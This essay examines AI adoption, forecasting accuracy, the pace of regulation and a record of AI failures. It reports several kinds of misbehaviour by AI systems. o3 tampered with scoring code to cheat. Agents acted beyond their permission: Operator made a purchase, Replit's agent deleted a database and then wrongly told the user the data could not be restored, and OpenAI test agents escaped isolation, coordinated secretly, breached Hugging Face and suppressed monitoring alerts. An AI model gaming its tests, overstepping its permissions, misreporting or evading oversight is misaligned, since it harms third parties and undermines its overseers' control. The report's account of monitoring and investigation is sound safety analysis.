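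GPT-5 combined a fast model with a slower reasoning model, and ChatGPT now chose between them using a program called a router. The choice depended on how complex the question was, what tools it needed and whether the user had asked for careful thought, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*. OpenAI kept training the router on data such as when users switched models by hand. The company made this system the default for all logged-in users, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

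Daily use among free users therefore rose at least sevenfold within days. For every 100 million free users, at least six million more were using a reasoning model each day. A software update can spread a capability without any decision by its users. Most of these people probably did not choose to use a reasoning model, so this was not adoption in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the episode as support for their view. Hardly anyone had used the new models when they were only available as an option, which fits their distinction between access and use. They count the router as progress in product design, and they can reasonably add that someone who gets a better answer to the same question hasn't reorganised their work. Most free users still did not use a reasoning model on a given day. But a fault in a model can harm people who never chose it, so how quickly a company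 can put a new model behind a familiar product matters for the feedback claim.

OpenAI could also reverse the change. In December 2025 it stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The following month it shortened the standard thinking time for paying users after observing that people preferred faster answers. In doing so, it accidentally reduced a setting meant for longer thinking, which it restored in February.

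By August 2026 paying users had a slider for the amount of reasoning, and free users were getting a "Think" button, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The button only makes the small free model reason for longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* notes that free users no longer had access to OpenAI's best reasoning models. The number of people who use a capability can therefore fall as abruptly as it rose, partly because of computing costs.

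Delegation is harder to spread by software update. When o3 came out in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AGI is not a milestone* that nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for booking travel. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, the company let ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, act in the background on some websites that require a login. The feature arrived by update, but users still have to request a task and sign in. An agent that responds to incoming emails or messages also pauses before any action that requires approval.

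### Users, spending and jobs

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which many people cite as proof of unprecedented adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the usual chart compares it with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and with services that began by invitation or subscription. They add that ChatGPT took another year to reach 200 million, as one would expect once curious people had tried it. By August 2026, a billion people were using it every week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), the Japanese version of its announcement. These counts may define a user differently, but the fivefold increase from 200 million is too large for that to explain.

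Generative AI also spread faster than the personal computer at first. About 40% of American adults used it within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas PCs took three years to reach 20%. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay replies that PCs were expensive and that their owners may have used them for many more hours. That objection is fair, but low cost is also a reason to expect AI to spread faster.

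Business spending on generative AI has grown much faster than hours of use, which rose about 28% a year. HatchWorks' *Generative AI Statistics* cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, 3.2 times as much as in 2024. This spending is evidence of strong demand, but some of it may have paid for experiments or for licences that employees barely used.

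The effects on jobs have been small so far. Tabarrok reports that over the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had increased their employment in the previous six months, and 2.0% said it had reduced it. The other 95.7% reported no change. Two years earlier, 2.8% had reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease, so the share reporting an effect fell slightly while the models improved.

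It is unclear whether these are percentages of all firms or only of firms that used AI. In the earlier round, the share reporting an effect was 5.4%, when only about 5% of firms used AI, which suggests that the Bureau counted only firms that used it. In that case, one in fifty firms that used AI had cut jobs because of it. If the percentages refer to all firms, about one in nine firms that used AI had done so, which would be much less reassuring. Either way, the survey counts each firm equally, regardless of how many people it dismissed.

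Company leaders give a similar account. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. They expected modest effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%. However, the survey was done before business use began growing faster in May 2026.

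There are signs that deeper use will affect jobs more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more functions or had invested in changing their operations around it. Workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link with cuts after accounting for those two factors. Factory electrification followed the same pattern. The essay also concedes that a few occupations, such as copywriters and translators, had already lost many jobs by 2025.

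However, employment is only a rough test of the impact claim. AI could influence thousands of decisions at a hospital, or cause serious harm at a firm, without changing the number of people employed there.

### Software, medicine, finance and law

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim about work where mistakes can do serious harm. They found "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" in such work and predicted that slow diffusion would remain the norm. The claim needs checking in each sector because the sectors differ so much.

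Adoption in software has come closest to being sudden. Google's DORA survey found that 90% of developers used AI in their work by September 2025, according to HatchWorks. That was 14 points higher than a year earlier, so about three quarters were already using AI before reasoning models became common. Reasoning models seem to have changed how much programmers depended on AI more than whether they used it, as the refusals to join METR's second trial suggest. Yet only 24% of respondents to Google's survey had high trust in AI-written code. Developers could use it without that trust because they could read and test it, but that protects them only if they keep checking.

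AI use has probably gone even further inside AI laboratories. METR guesses that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which implies heavy use in plainly consequential work within about two years of the first reasoning models. This use barely affects business survey results because a few laboratories are a negligible fraction of American firms. It is the best evidence so far against the impact claim, although heavy use doesn't by itself mean that the laboratories have authorized AI to act unsupervised.

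AI adoption in medicine looks fast in business surveys, but doctors were slow to start using chatbots to check diagnoses. In early October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the national average, according to Kent Applied. Nursing and residential homes used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. A second opinion can help a doctor catch mistakes even if the chatbot is unreliable, and the doctor remains liable for the decision. The second-opinion figures support the essay for the period before reasoning models, but they are too old to show whether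 those models changed medical practice.

Finance adopted AI earlier than most sectors. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use in finance and insurance at 33.9% in May 2026, compared with 19.8% nationally and about 14% in retail. The rate in finance had not changed significantly since December. In an earlier study, Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, including insurance risk. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the modern kind of neural network behind language models. An insurer can adopt a chatbot for its staff and still set premiums the old way. Because the survey does not show which decisions AI influences, the high rate of use in finance neither refutes nor confirms the essay.

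Law is the hardest of the four to judge. The Census Bureau groups law firms with accountants, engineers and consultants under professional services, where half or more of the very large firms use AI. A lawyer might use it to sort incoming requests, where the right answer is clear, or to prepare a court filing, where experts can disagree about strategy. The essay predicts that the second kind of work will change the profession most, but benchmarks measure that kind worst. Narayanan and Kapoor add that competition can absorb the gains, because if lawyers on both sides draft faster, each may file more documents.

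These sectors are also less separate than they look in the surveys. Hospitals, banks and courts all depend on software, and programmers have adopted AI faster than doctors, bankers or judges are likely to. A hospital can keep AI out of diagnosis and still use a records system that contains AI-written code.

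## Did forecasters and institutions keep pace?

Forecasters predicted most AI test scores for 2025 fairly well, but they badly underestimated progress in mathematics and the revenue of AI companies. Lawmakers acted more slowly than the models improved. California's law on the most powerful models took effect 476 days after OpenAI released the preview of o1. In that time, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete grew about twelvefold, according to METR's estimated trend.

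Surprise matters because preparation takes time. If a government needs two years to prepare for a new capability, it can be ready for a huge advance that experts foresee three years ahead, but not for a moderate one that nobody foresees. Measuring a discontinuity in years of earlier progress misses this, because it compares the advance with the past trend rather than with what people expected. The jump of 2024 equalled only 8 to 18 months of earlier progress, but it could still have caught people unprepared.

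### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked people to predict the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people. They were an unusual group, since AI Digest had recruited most of them through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

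| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (problems from professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems on which an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
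| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, but some of the forecasters already knew about most of the rise when they answered. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) note in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 partway through.

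Ajeya Cotra recorded her forecasts on 13 December, a week before the o3 announcement, and finished third in the survey. When she reviewed them in January 2026, she found that she had expected somewhat too much progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3's score had surprised her.

Forecasters' worst miss on a benchmark was Cybench, where they expected a gain of about 1.1 in log-odds and the models gained about 2.1. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen forecasters had given. Some had not extended the existing trend. Many had also assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, so part of the error was about companies' behaviour. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters overestimated progress, expecting scores to climb almost to the test's ceiling.

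Forecasters in the survey also predicted how dangerous OpenAI would rate its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would do the same, and both did. The median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, but it did too. A model can be rated high for giving people with basic training meaningfully better help in creating such a threat. Events with a 30% chance happen often, so this alone is not a bad miss. But Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much help models could give.

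Although the forecasters expected AI to transform the world within years, they put revenue at about half of what it turned out to be. This was partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By that December, the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year. Tripling this would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew nearly fivefold. Cotra also made her biggest mistake on revenue, forecasting $17 billion.

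Forecasters overestimated public concern, which barely rose. Legislators therefore probably felt less pressure from voters than forecasters had expected, while the industry grew much faster.

### Mathematics came early

Forecasts made further ahead did worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with events. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three others about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

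General caution about technology doesn't explain this, because the same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend. Their accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their views on existential risk, so a government can't use these results to decide whose long-term warnings to trust.

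A later panel by the same institute asked more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Both groups gave a median chance of about 20% that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, about the equations of fluid flow. More than 1,000 AI researchers had answered a similar question in December 2024, and their median date was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

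The prize rules may explain some of the panel's caution. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize only after a solution has been out in a suitable publication for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the institute's article, relied on the two-year rule when he gave a 2% chance for 2027. He may well be right on the terms of the question, but anyone who used his forecast to decide when to prepare for such mathematics would have prepared too late.

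Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. His main reason was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Hassabis's date was off by only a few months, although another company solved one first. Mayland had to decide whether the remark was a serious estimate or hype, and he thought many of the other panellists might never have seen it.

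AI progress could surprise mathematicians too. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* describes how Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, bet in 2025 against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He had conceded the bet by August 2026.

Company leaders more often expected too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks three of their predictions for 2025 as missed: Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code, Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce. The site collects the loudest predictions, so it will find many failures. Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

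Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most but still underestimated progress. In August 2025 he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. The record was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output up to now.

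Programming shows a similar pattern. On the hardest problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. According to Todd, the benchmark's record had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Even forecasters who had learned from these mistakes could fall behind within weeks. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February. Cotra soon judged her forecast much too low and guessed that the year-end figure would exceed 100 hours.

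### The laws that followed

Governments had begun work on AI laws before reasoning models existed. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, six weeks before the preview of o1. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on powerful models, 17 days after the preview. He signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The dates below show when rules and advice arrived, but most of these measures were not responses to o1.

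| Date | Measure | Days after the o1 preview |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | First full International AI Safety Report | 139 |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 324 |
| October 2025 | First interim update to the International AI Safety Report | about 400 |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | 476 |
| 2 August 2026 | European Commission gains power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 689 |
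| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect | 841 |
| 2028 | Illinois's audits begin | at least 1,206 |

The International AI Safety Report, a review of research by experts from many countries led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, adapted most directly. The experts finished writing the first edition on 5 December 2024, fifteen days before OpenAI announced o3, and Bengio added a note about o3 before publication. The organisers then decided that an annual report was too slow for the field and began publishing shorter updates between editions. The October 2025 update attributed recent gains mainly to reasoning training and answer-time computation rather than to larger models. It appeared about ten months after o3's announcement, and governments had no obligation to act on it.

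SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it gives legal protection to employees who raise concerns. New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours for a report. Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028.

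The EU law will take longest to apply in full. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

### Why training computation is a weaker guide now

The EU and California both use training computation to decide which models need special attention. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is 10^26. Lawmakers chose this measure because developers can calculate it before testing a model, and because models trained with more computation had generally been more capable.

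Reasoning training weakened that connection. Epoch AI's central estimate was that it improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining would, while probably adding less than 20% to training computation. On that estimate, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could, after reasoning training, match an older kind of model trained with 2 × 10^26 on the tests that benefit most. The older model would be above California's threshold, but the reasoning model's official count would rise to no more than 2.4 × 10^25, far below it.

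DeepSeek's R1 is a real example. The company pretrained the underlying model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and V3 uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to process each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

operations, about a third of the EU's threshold. R1's reinforcement learning was too cheap to make up the difference. Yet R1 scored slightly higher than o1 on the 2024 AIME, and anyone could download it.

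The computation a model uses to answer questions creates a separate problem, because it happens after the training computation has been counted. When o3 used about 172 times as much computation on each ARC-AGI puzzle, its score rose from 75.7% to 87.5% with no change in its training computation. A customer with enough money can therefore get better results from a model than its regulator saw when classifying it. Running many cheap copies at once could have a similar effect.

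The thresholds are still useful as a first filter, since the largest companies' newest models tend to exceed them. The European Commission can also change its threshold, or classify a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. California's SB 53 counts computation for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as pretraining, and requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. The biggest gap is in the coverage of small developers with efficient models. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company could escape them even if its model exceeded 10^26 operations.

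### What can change in 476 days

OpenAI released the preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. If time horizons double every 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023, they grow over those 476 days by a factor of

2^(476/131) ≈ 12

Over 16 months, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, implies growth of about eightfold to 22-fold. At the older pace of one doubling every 196 days, the growth would have been about fivefold. A legislature that takes 16 months to act would therefore have faced much more capable models even without the acceleration.

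The calculation is unfair to California, because SB 53 came into force only 94 days after Newsom signed it. Most of the delay came from politics, including the veto of the earlier bill. The calculation also understates New York's delay, because the same doubling time would imply growth of more than eightyfold by the time the RAISE Act takes effect.

But laws don't always need to keep up with each model. A rule that requires a company to report an incident within 15 days is as useful for a model that can do ten-hour tasks as for one that can do ten-minute tasks. Many older rules also apply to AI without mentioning it. An American lender must give specific reasons for refusing someone credit, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. Software that diagnoses disease can count as a medical device, which generally needs a regulator's clearance before sale. Neither rule became obsolete when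 OpenAI released o1, whereas a law that listed dangerous capabilities in detail would have needed constant revision.

This reply is convincing for harm that occurs when a regulated organisation uses AI. It is less convincing for misuse, since a criminal doesn't need a licence from a banking or medical regulator to use a general-purpose model. Flexible duties also make companies, rather than the legislature, responsible for keeping up with AI. Under SB 53 a developer writes its own plan, so the law can stay current only if the developer notices new dangers and updates the plan in time. Independent auditors could check this, but Illinois won't require them until 2028.

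### How PHP's developers fixed two flaws

Institutions can move much faster when someone shows them a concrete danger. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites, fixed two flaws that could let a stranger run code on someone else's server. AI-assisted audits had revealed how serious the problem was, so the case tests how quickly defenders can respond to what AI finds, rather than to the failure of an AI system.

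PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a flaw that appeared when a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment. PHP could then leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, corrupting its memory. A developer found the first signs in 2024 while fixing a different problem from an outside audit, but nobody could find a way to exploit them. Every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking compatibility with older software or forcing changes to many independent extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stalled and restarted for months in what the foundation calls a "structural failure".

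The security firm Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026, as part of an OpenAI programme. On 11 August it reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. The repair became the foundation's top security priority, and the developers released it on 21 October, 71 days after the reports.

At a 131-day doubling time, time horizons would grow by less than 50% in 71 days. Counting from the first signs in 2024, the repair took at least 21 months, long enough for time horizons to grow roughly thirtyfold at that rate. The developers knew about the weakness throughout but acted quickly only after someone demonstrated an attack.

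Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attack attempts began on 17 October. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that rumours then spread on social media and Calif mistakenly published a video revealing more details. The software distributor Chainguard also released the fix early, which let attackers study it before most users could install it. The foundation brought its own release forward by a day, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

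By 26 October one research group had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 internet addresses (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Another researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers he had deliberately made vulnerable. There was no known mass exploitation. In December, Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks can't settle that question, because a successful emergency response would have produced the same result.

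A published fix also protects only those who install it. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive the fix. Cisco researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get the fix.

The PHP developers learned from the episode. The PHP Foundation has hired more security staff, and the security team is changing its process so that a majority can decide. But AI has given them much more to do. Since July they have published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps them sort the reports, while a person still makes every decision and works on every fix. Two days after the October release, someone disclosed another serious PHP flaw, and its fix had still not been released on 19 November, according to Arghire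 (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*.

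## Have AI failures given gradual, visible warning?

AI failures since early 2025 have given plenty of warning, and most of the early ones did little harm. The companies involved usually responded within days or weeks, but each tended to fix only its own product. The most serious failure so far was the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI staff had seen early signs of it in May, but the people who later handled the problem didn't know what those signs meant.

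A failure gives useful feedback if it meets four conditions. People have to see it and identify its cause, or they won't know what to repair. It has to do less harm than later failures could, or the lesson comes too late. People also have to change their practice because of it.

| Made public | Failure | Who noticed it | Harm | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI's Operator bought groceries without permission | The customer | $31.43 | OpenAI promised better checks before purchases |
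| June 2025 | o3 cheated on its tests | METR | None | METR and OpenAI tried out a monitor for cheating |
| July 2025 | Replit's agent deleted a live database | The customer | One customer's data, later recovered | Replit separated live databases from those used for development |
| November 2025 | Spies used Claude for most of a hacking campaign | Anthropic | Breaches at a few of about 30 targets | Anthropic banned the accounts and improved detection |
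| July 2026 | OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Compromised servers and some stolen private data | OpenAI paused some training and extended its monitoring |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests | OpenAI | None | OpenAI cancelled the release |

### Eggs and a deleted database

Operator was an agent that used a web browser on a customer's behalf. In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs available for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees and a tip, although OpenAI had said Operator would ask before making a purchase. OpenAI admitted the mistake and said it was improving how Operator asked for confirmation. This was close to an ideal warning because the harm was small, the failure was public and the company responded, but outsiders couldn't measure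 how well the improved check worked.

The next case did more damage. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose tools let people create software by describing what they want. In July 2025 the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, although he had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

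Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the databases that agents use during development from the ones that hold customers' real data. This was a good fix because it still works if an agent ignores its instructions again, but it protects only Replit's customers. In December 2025 a user of Antigravity, Google's new coding tool, reported that its agent had wiped an entire drive after he asked it to clear some temporary files. Google's developers could have read about the Replit case and easily learned from it that an agent shouldn't be able to delete things it has no need to touch.

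### o3 and the scoring code

Operator and Replit's agent may have misunderstood their instructions or lost track of them. That doesn't explain o3's behavior when METR tested it on programming and research tasks before its release. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 sometimes tampered with the scoring software, or found the stored answer and copied it, instead of solving the problem.

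An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's main set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one of those problems, it eventually cheated in every run. One possible reason for the higher rate is that the model could read all of the scoring code on RE-Bench, which made the code easier to get around and may have prompted the model to try.

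When METR asked o3 whether a plan to cheat matched what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It also cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when told that the task would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences. METR's explanation is that cheating often earns rewards in training.

METR considered the behaviour fairly harmless in itself, because o3 described its tricks openly and the programs it wrote usually failed in ways that anyone could spot. METR was more concerned that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The visible failures would then stop while the fault remained, so METR recommended that developers repair the scoring code instead.

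METR also found a promising way to detect cheating. In a pilot with OpenAI, it used a second AI model to read o3's chains of reasoning from 2,752 past queries and flag the suspicious ones. METR's researchers checked the flagged examples and found that o3 had been reasoning about how to cheat. So by June 2025 OpenAI knew that its models cheated, roughly why, and how to detect it.

### An espionage campaign

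In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack. This was misuse rather than a malfunction, since the hackers misled Claude about their purpose and it then did broadly what they wanted.

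The espionage campaign had a smaller forerunner. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. A person was much more closely involved in that operation than in the espionage campaign. Anthropic banned the criminal's accounts and developed new ways to detect similar activity. These measures didn't prevent the espionage campaign, but they may have helped Anthropic detect it weeks later, in mid-September.

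Outsiders learned less from this case than they could have. Almost everything known about it comes from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that the company had not published the technical traces that would help other defenders recognise the same attackers. Claude's errors limited the damage. It sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its work. This slowed them down, but better models will give defenders less of this accidental protection.

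### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them on isolated computers, with many of the safeguards that protect its public products switched off. The models got out of the isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for something that would help them cheat on the test.

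The harm therefore arose during testing, before any public deployment. OpenAI (2026) said that the released model GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part, but a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible. The test exposed another company to the models' faults, although people usually think of testing as the stage at which a developer can find faults safely.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack, while some refused and left. Many of those that joined recognised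 that the attack was outside their task but took part because they expected it to help the group.

Most of this effort was pointless even from the agents' point of view. Many of them had been told to exploit a weakness that couldn't be exploited. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that a grader would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method, so they could have submitted the answers days earlier.

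### What OpenAI saw before July

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message on 12 May, during a training run. In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents generated so much traffic that they knocked out the shared software service they were using to communicate, and OpenAI's security team began investigating the next day.

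The leaders of that investigation did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault, removed the stolen access and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then resumed testing. On 8 July, the day it finished the rebuild, agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face three days later.

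OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, about eight weeks after its staff had first seen the behaviour. By then Hugging Face had detected, stopped and announced the attack. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that someone had already alerted the FBI. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

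The monitoring method that METR and OpenAI had tried on o3 could have helped. By 2026 OpenAI was using similar monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI later ran its current monitors over the records and concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

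The explanation of the cause also changed. OpenAI first wrote that the models were trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR later found that they focused more on the grader. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to unwanted strategies because their tasks were so hard.

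OpenAI now points to four habits: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on other agents' goals. There is good evidence for the persistence. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded the cheating. It believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work in teams, but this is harder to establish.

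No outsider has confirmed this account of the causes. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the planned remedies would work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says it marked any removal that mattered to its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, work that could take weeks or months.

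### How well the repairs held

In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, moved staff to safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It isolated its test computers more strictly and began training agents to stop when a task is impossible. It also extended its monitors to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When one of the most serious alarms goes off, staff now have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

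By 18 November OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models inside and outside the company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But in early October it had disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI found and disclosed this weakness itself, which is better than what happened in May, but the weakness was in the safeguard it had chosen to rely on more heavily.

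Alabama opened an investigation in August, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants a court to declare this conduct a public nuisance and order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

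OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. That complaint may be fair, but if every laboratory knew about the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The court has not yet ruled, and a judgment could take years.

The lawsuit was possible only because the public knew what had happened, but OpenAI could probably have kept quiet about its role. Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the new state laws require companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face would still have announced the attack, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible.

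### A warning before release

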